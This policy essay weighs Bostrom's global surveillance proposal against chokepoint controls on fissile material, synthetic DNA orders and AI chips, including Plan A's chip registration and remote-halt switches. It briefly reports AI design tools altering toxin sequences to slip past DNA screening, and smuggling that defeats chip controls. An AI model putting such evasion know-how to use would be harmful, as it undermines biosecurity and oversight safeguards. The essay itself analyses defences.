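At Bostrom's minimum estimate of one undeterrable person in a million, a world of eight billion people has 8,000 plotters. Suppose, for illustration, that a screening system flags all of them and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of everybody else. It would name eight million innocent people, or 1,000 for each plotter:

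chance that a flagged person is a plotter = 8,000 ÷ (8,000 + 8,000,000) ≈ 0.1 per cent

The ratio gets worse if plotters are rarer. If one person in 100 million were a plotter, there would be 80 of them, and the same system would flag 100,000 innocent people for each plotter.

How much this matters depends on what happens to the people flagged. In the Panopticon, an officer would usually begin by asking for an explanation over an audio link, which most people could tolerate occasionally. Bostrom also imagines that a government without full surveillance might adopt a harsher policy, jailing anyone judged, based on unreliable indicators, to have more than a 1 per cent chance of trying to destroy a city. The system in the example would need to be ten times more accurate to meet that threshold. Bostrom expects that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would strongly support jailing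 100 innocent people for every genuine plotter. With 8,000 plotters, that would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners, compared with the roughly 11 million people now in the world's prisons.

A second check would clear many innocent people but let some plotters through. If investigators cleared 99 per cent of the eight million, 80,000 would remain under suspicion, or ten for each plotter. If they also cleared a tenth of the plotters, 800 would go free, and in Bostrom's scenario each of them could destroy a city. If one plotter could kill billions with a pathogen, the system would have to catch all 8,000. Officers under that pressure would probably treat weak evidence as strong, which would raise the number of false alarms again.

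The software would also need to recognise dangerous work. Growing a pathogen takes some distinctive equipment, but someone building a bomb from glass, metal and a battery might look much like someone mending a lamp.

### What would it cost?

Bostrom thinks the system would be affordable at $140 per person per year, though he does not add up the cost of its parts. That price is still just under 1 per cent of world output at current figures, but it would take 17.5 per cent of output in a country that produces $800 per person, so rich countries would have to pay for poor ones.

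At present, the software alone could cost more than $140 per person a year. Suppose an AI model examines one image a second from each person's tag, each image counts as 250 tokens (the units in which AI companies charge), and a million tokens cost 10 cents. The bill would be $2.16 a day, or about $790 a year. But *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites estimates that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. A ninefold fall would bring the $790 down to about $88.

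False alarms could be the largest expense. If the software raised one false alarm per person per year, and an officer spent five minutes on each, the world would need about 370,000 officers. With one false alarm per person per day, it would need 135 million, who would cost about $4 trillion a year at $30,000 each. Bostrom argues that the system could pay for itself by nearly eliminating many kinds of crime, which would save money on police, courts and prisons. That is possible only if the software is accurate enough to keep the number of officers small.

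### Could the system itself become the catastrophe?

Bostrom acknowledges that surveillance could help despots resist rebellion and that a world government captured by a harmful ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. Maxwell Tabarrok develops this worry in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, arguing that a global surveillance state would probably increase the overall risk of catastrophe.

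His evidence is that states have come closer than anyone else to causing devastation on Bostrom's scale. The Mongol conquests may have killed more than 10 per cent of the world's population, and the Khmer Rouge killed nearly 20 per cent of Cambodia's. A state that had to prevent every catastrophe would first have to stay in power, so it would have a reason to crush dissent and to block even harmless inventions that might enrich its rivals. It would also want nuclear weapons and powerful AI to enforce its authority, though it would exist partly to protect people from them.

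Tabarrok also doubts that a world government would use its power well. Bostrom says that effective global governance would make it trivial to stop states from using a devastating weapon, since the authority could forbid it. But most governments could already tax carbon emissions or traffic congestion at home, and few do. Many subsidise fossil fuels instead, because the people who gain from subsidies lobby harder than the people who pay for them.

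The economist Bryan Caplan made a related argument in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008). Totalitarian governments have usually ended through defeat in war, or because their leaders lost faith in the system, partly by seeing how much better people lived elsewhere. The Khmer Rouge, for example, lost power because Vietnam invaded Cambodia. A world government would have no neighbours to defeat it or to show its leaders a better way of life. Caplan guessed that there was a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within a thousand years and last for at least a thousand more. Nobody can check this number, but the mechanism behind it is plausible and applies directly to Bostrom's proposal.

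Tabarrok's remedy is faster progress on many fronts, which he thinks will produce an antidote to each danger, such as better vaccines against engineered viruses. This works only if an antidote exists and arrives in time, and eighty years after Hiroshima there is still no reliable defence against a large nuclear attack. Tabarrok accepts that moderate policing of the riskiest technologies could help, and gives the restraint of nuclear weapons as an example. In practice, this position is closer to tiered regimes than to unrestricted invention.

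#### Why not wait for the danger to appear?

Bostrom argues that waiting is risky because a dangerous recipe could spread much faster than anyone could build reliable surveillance. If a surveillance system is built early and left mostly unused, he suggests making it harder to abuse by dividing control among several independent bodies. All of them would have to consent before anyone could switch it on, and each would see only the information it needed. He also argues that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a more dangerous one begun in a panic.

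These safeguards would help, but they depend on the independence of the bodies that hold the keys, and a government that controlled all appointments to those bodies could defeat the safeguards. If people considered lasting tyranny as bad as devastation, the system would have to reduce the risk of devastation by more than it increased the risk of tyranny. The standard should arguably be higher, because Bostrom counts a disaster that kills 15 per cent of humanity as devastation, and the survivors of such a disaster could rebuild.

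The need to prepare early also supports measures that give governments much less power. Governments can stockpile protective equipment, build spare vaccine factories and keep registers of who owns dangerous machines. Within hours of a discovery, an official could use such a register to order the owners to stop work, without having watched anyone else. But a register would not help if the weapon needed only household materials, so the timing argument for worldwide control remains strong for easy nukes.

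### When does one state outside the rules defeat them?

Partial cooperation can be enough to solve some problems. When nearly every country agreed to phase out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, a small amount of cheating delayed the layer's recovery but did not prevent it. But a pathogen that can kill billions could spread from one release in one country to all the others. Bostrom says it would be "unacceptable if even a single state fails" to control its citizens in that case, even if the state held back out of respect for privacy.

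Preventing every release would require each state to be extremely reliable. If each of 195 states had a 99.9 per cent chance of preventing a release in any given year, and their failures were independent, the chance that all of them succeeded that year would be 82 per cent. A release would occur in about one year out of every five or six. To reduce the yearly chance of a release to 1 per cent, each state would need a 99.995 per cent chance of preventing one.

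A single state outside worldwide rules defeats them if people there can get the means to cause harm that could reach everyone. Other countries can often protect themselves with their own rules if the harm stays local, or refuse to supply the means if those are scarce. Every state needs to police its own people almost perfectly only when the harm can spread everywhere and the means are available everywhere.

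Rules that only some countries follow can also change who does the dangerous work. Tabarrok's example is a ban on using lasers to enrich uranium. Companies such as GE and Hitachi would obey it and stop using the method to make power-station fuel, while North Korea would ignore it, so the ban might restrain the safest users most.

Worldwide success does not always require a world government, however. The campaign against smallpox had to reach every country because an outbreak anywhere could spread. It eradicated the disease by 1980 without any power to overrule states. But no state wanted its people to have smallpox, whereas a government may see advantages in a powerful AI model or a new weapon and so have more reason to evade controls.

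### Control at a chokepoint

A regime can have worldwide reach while inspecting very few people if everyone who wants the dangerous technology must pass through the same chokepoint. A useful chokepoint has few suppliers, an input that is hard to replace, and some way to trace where that input goes. The nuclear safeguards described earlier depend on all three. Inspectors count uranium and plutonium, and do not inspect the billions of people who own neither.

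Chokepoints also make false alarms easier to handle. If DNA companies received a million orders a year and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of them, they would produce only 10,000 false alarms, even though that error rate is ten times the surveillance system's. Six full-time employees could resolve these at an hour each, and an innocent customer would face a delay and a few questions instead of a visit from the police.

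### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Researchers who need a piece of DNA usually order it from a specialist company, which builds the molecule from a text file of the sequence and posts it to them. This lets a laboratory work on a gene without having the organism it came from, but it might also let a customer obtain parts of a dangerous virus without access to a secure freezer.

A responsible seller of synthetic DNA checks both the sequence and the customer. Software compares the sequence with databases of pathogens and toxins, and an expert reviews any close match, since harmless organisms share many genes with harmful ones. Staff also check who the customer is, whether their institution exists, and whether the work makes sense. A university group that studies influenza vaccines, for example, may have a good reason to order an influenza gene. If the answers are unconvincing, the company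 can refuse the order and tell the authorities. Several large companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed to screen orders this way.

Some DNA sellers do not screen orders, and customers can look for those sellers. Each company also sees only its own orders, so none knows what a customer has bought elsewhere. In a test with the FBI's approval, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered fragments of the 1918 pandemic influenza virus from 38 sellers, and 36 shipped them. The fragments were harmless, and turning pieces of DNA into a working virus takes considerable skill, but the result suggests the screening was much weaker than it looked.

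Technology is also making screening harder. Microsoft researchers reported in 2025 that AI design tools could alter the sequences of known toxins so that screening software missed some of them. They worked with the companies on a correction that caught nearly all the variants most likely to be dangerous. Desktop synthesis machines are a more basic problem, because a laboratory that owns one doesn't need to place an order. Bostrom's idea of selling synthesis only as a service would close this gap. Manufacturers could also build screening into the machines and sell them only to vetted customers.

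#### American, European and British rules

The rules have not yet caught up with these problems.

- **United States.** A 2024 White House framework told researchers with federal money to buy only from sellers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days. The deadline passed without a new version, and laboratories were unsure what they had to do. The framework depended on research grants, so it did not bind private buyers who took no federal money.
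- **European Union.** In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make sellers of the most sensitive synthetic DNA and equipment check their orders and customers. It becomes law only if the European Parliament and the member states' governments approve it.
- **United Kingdom.** The government published screening guidance for sellers and buyers in October 2024. It is voluntary.

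Of these approaches, only the European one would place a legal duty on sellers regardless of who funds the customer. The duty probably belongs with sellers, because there are far fewer of them than customers. But customers could still order from companies outside Europe. A worldwide screening agreement would need every country with a synthesis industry to join, but it wouldn't need every country to watch its citizens.

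### Controlling AI chips

Training the most capable AI models takes large numbers of specialised chips, which are much easier to count than people who can write AI software. The most detailed proposal for using this chokepoint is Plan A, from *AI 2040* (2026) by the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo. The group recommends Plan A but does not predict that it will happen. In the plan's scenario, the United States and China make a deal that delays *superintelligence*, AI far more capable than any human, from 2030 to 2040.

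#### How Plan A would work

The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write Plan A but is not a co-author, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) why chips suit this kind of control. Only a few companies design them, such as Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China, and only a few factories can make them. Most existing chips are in data centres that use as much electricity as a power station produces. The planners estimate that governments could trace 98.5 per cent of them, partly from manufacturers' sales records.

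Alexander lists the main rules in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*:

- Chip factories would register with their government and accept inspections.
- Buyers would also register, and would need permission to resell chips.
- Data centres would register, accept inspections, and meet high standards of protection against cyberattacks.
- Companies that train AI would publish basic facts, such as the size of each training run, and let others verify that they were running the code they claimed.
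- Chips would eventually contain software that let either the United States or China halt them at any time. Cruder switches would do until that software was ready.

Each country would send inspectors to the other's sites. They would agree on a limit on how capable AI models could be, and raise it together. Other countries could join, and in return would get data centres on their territory, access to the models, and a share of the wealth AI produced.

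China or the United States might still hide the remaining 1.5 per cent of chips. The planners calculate that a secret project of that size would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. In a discussion of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a defender of the plan estimated that such a project would have about a thirtieth of the computing power the leading laboratories had before the deal. Both forecasts come from supporters of the plan and depend on how quickly AI methods improve.

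#### Does chip control amount to a panopticon?

Critics have called Plan A a "global panopticon". According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, one of the main criticisms of the plan is that controls over computing power are authoritarian or even totalitarian.

Alexander replies that the rules resemble American regulation of controlled substances, such as the anxiety drug Xanax and the stimulant Adderall. Manufacturers must register and accept inspections, pharmacies must keep the drugs secure, and every sale to a patient goes into a state database. This annoys doctors and patients and sometimes contributes to shortages, but a month's supply of Xanax still costs about $14. Alexander guesses that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries for regulatory burden.

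He also points out that governments and companies already do similar things with little protest. In January 2026, the Trump administration required chipmakers to check their customers, and their customers' customers, before certain export sales. OpenAI had banned the account of a Canadian who later killed eight people, after about a dozen employees debated whether to warn the police. Plan A would ask consumer AI services not to store conversations, which could give people more privacy than they have now.

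The comparison with medicines is convincing on the main point, because inspecting a chip factory does not require watching anyone at home. A chip such as Nvidia's H100 costs about $40,000, so ordinary laptops and phones would be exempt. But drug control can work despite many failures, because a stolen box of Xanax may harm a few people, while a large enough stock of stolen chips could undermine the whole agreement. Chip control might therefore need much more intrusive enforcement than drug control, and Alexander himself notes that the ban on cocaine led to police raids and armed cartels.

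Smuggling shows how hard enforcement could be. According to Gomes, American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At $40,000 each, that is about 4,000 chips, which could carry out 10²⁵ operations in about ten weeks at the speed assumed in the earlier example of the EU's threshold. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) concludes that smugglers are probably taking large volumes of AI chips into China. Joint inspections with China might reduce smuggling, since China would have less reason to tolerate it.

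#### Open-weight models

After 2030, Plan A would stop companies from training new *open-weight* models, which anybody can download and run. Governments would not search people's computers for older ones. Alexander accepts that the ban is a real loss of freedom. He supports it mainly because a company can add safeguards to a model it hosts itself, but cannot recall one that people have already downloaded. He also doubts that companies will keep giving away models that may cost $10 billion to train. In place of open weights, companies would have to publish their research methods, so that others with enough chips could build comparable models.

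That exchange could weaken the plan's protection, because published methods would also help a secret project. The planners would limit this risk by improving models mainly through more computing power. Alexander worries instead that a less idealistic government might adopt the ban but drop the requirement to publish.

The essay *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* objects that open weights protect more than just the few people who run models at home, because a medium-sized company can keep its data on its own servers and privacy-minded firms can offer services to the public. In the discussion, a Plan A author replied that the plan "would still work OK without the open-weights ban". The author conceded that terrorists would probably engineer pandemics eventually without the ban, but thought better defences might prevent the worst outcomes.

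Gomes opposes restricting access for a different reason. Many poorer countries cannot afford to train their own models, and he argues that without open ones they would have to depend on a few foreign companies or turn to unsupervised suppliers. He would keep open models and put safeguards into the chips that run them, under an international body with a role like the IAEA's. He acknowledges that it would be difficult to make the safeguards work on older chips too, as they would have to.

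#### Who would decide when to stop the chips?

If either side could halt the other's chips, cheating would be dangerous for both. The critical essay argues that this would be less stable than nuclear deterrence. Radar can show that missiles are in the air, but experts may disagree about whether an AI project has become dangerous. A government might also halt the other's chips for an unrelated reason, such as gaining an advantage over a rival whose economy depends more on AI. The essay criticizes Plan A for saying a great deal about visibility and very little about how the two governments would settle disputes. A Plan A author replied that letting governments handle cases one by one seemed preferable, and invited others to propose something better.

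Supporters describe the deal as "trustless", meaning that neither side has to trust the other to keep its promises. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, replies that each side would still have to trust the inspectors, the monitoring equipment, the initial declarations of how many chips exist, and whoever judges the evidence. He adds that many of the necessary systems don't exist yet. Heim (2025), of the research organisation RAND, is more hopeful that states could eventually verify rules for AI projects that use thousands of chips, but thinks much of the technology still needs development. An agreement signed now would therefore have to rely heavily on human inspectors.

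An agreement would at least be reciprocal. Fudan University describes an American export rule under which projects with more than 1,000 chips would probably need Washington's prior approval. Applicants would have to reveal sensitive commercial information and would learn nothing about American projects in return. China has much less reason to cooperate with such a rule than with a reciprocal agreement.

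#### How long would the chokepoint last?

Chip control gets weaker as developers learn to do more with fewer chips. Suppose a dangerous model needs 100,000 chips today and better methods cut that number to a third each year, the rate in Anthropic's earlier example. The model would need about 400 chips after five years and two after ten. Better chips would make the number fall even faster. Alexander agrees that once university-grade computers could train a dangerous model, no deal could guarantee that nobody was hiding one. This is one reason Plan A aims to finish its work within a decade or two.

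Ordinary devices could eventually need controls too. The planners estimate that training one leading model would require linking 5 to 10 per cent of today's phones and computers, which would be very hard to do secretly. If production of consumer devices seemed likely to roughly double, they would consider capping it with tradable permits or redesigning the chips so that they couldn't train AI.

#### Would lighter rules be enough?

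Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare four possible futures and rate the one with "light-touch" regulation "extremely unsafe". Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers extinction the likely result of building superintelligence soon. They expect governments to take more control as AI becomes important to military power, and have seen no credible account of how light-touch regulation could remain stable. They also expect developers to release dangerous models openly, and think that biological weapons are easier to make than to defend against.

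They prefer building an "Off Switch", the legal and technical ability to halt dangerous AI development worldwide, and then halting it. They rate the risks of losing control of AI, of misuse and of war as low under this plan, but the risk of locking in bad values or an authoritarian government as medium, the same as under light-touch regulation. So even strong supporters of worldwide control do not claim that it would reduce the danger that concerns Tabarrok most.

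Their argument is stronger against voluntary promises than against binding tiered rules. A law that required safeguards at each capability threshold and let inspectors stop training runs would be much stricter than the light-touch future they describe. It still wouldn't cover developers in countries without such a law, so chip controls may be useful even to people who reject a worldwide halt.

#### Could chip controls spread to other uses?

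A switch built into chips to stop AI training might later be used for other restrictions. A government could demand that chips block encrypted messaging or unlicensed software, and once every chip had the switch, adding another restriction would cost little. In a small commercial precedent, Nvidia sold graphics cards in 2021 that deliberately ran slowly when mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Users found ways around the limit within about a year, so such controls can fail and still make people trust their computers less.

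A commenter on the critical essay argues more generally that for any plan that limits dangerous AI without concentrating power, there is a similar plan that gives the people in charge more power, and they have every reason to choose it. A Plan A author replied that the same is true of the alternatives and that Plan A at least spreads advanced AI among more countries and companies. That is a fair defence, but it doesn't remove the risk. Limiting the controls by law to expensive data-centre chips, and requiring legislators to renew them every few years, would reduce the risk somewhat. Extending the controls to laptops and phones would give up most of the advantage that a chokepoint has over surveillance.

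### Which conditions call for worldwide control?

The need for worldwide rules depends mainly on how far one failure of a technology can spread. Whether those rules can work without monitoring everyone depends mainly on how scarce the technology's inputs are. The number of sites affects the cost of inspection, and warning time determines whether officials can still act after they notice a problem. The ratings below are judgements based on the cases in this and earlier sections.

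| | Fissile material | Synthetic DNA | AI chips | Bostrom's "easy nukes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Scarcity of inputs** | High: only costly plants make material suitable for bombs | Low to medium: many companies sell DNA, and desktop machines are spreading | High for now: few companies design the chips and few factories make them | None: glass, metal and batteries are everywhere |
| **Number of sites** | More than 1,400 facilities and other locations under international inspection | Many sellers and a very large number of laboratories | A few advanced factories, but many data centres | Any home |
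| **Detectability** | High at declared sites, lower at secret plants | Medium for orders, low for work inside a laboratory | High for large data centres, low for small groups of chips | Very low without watching people directly |
| **Warning time** | Weeks if a state already has highly enriched uranium, usually years if it starts from nothing | Days or weeks after an order, possibly none after a release | Often months during training, perhaps none once somebody copies a dangerous model | Hours or days |
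| **Reach of one failure** | A city, or much more if it starts a nuclear war | Possibly the whole world, if it leads to a pandemic | Uncertain, possibly the whole world | One city for each bomb, but many people could make one |
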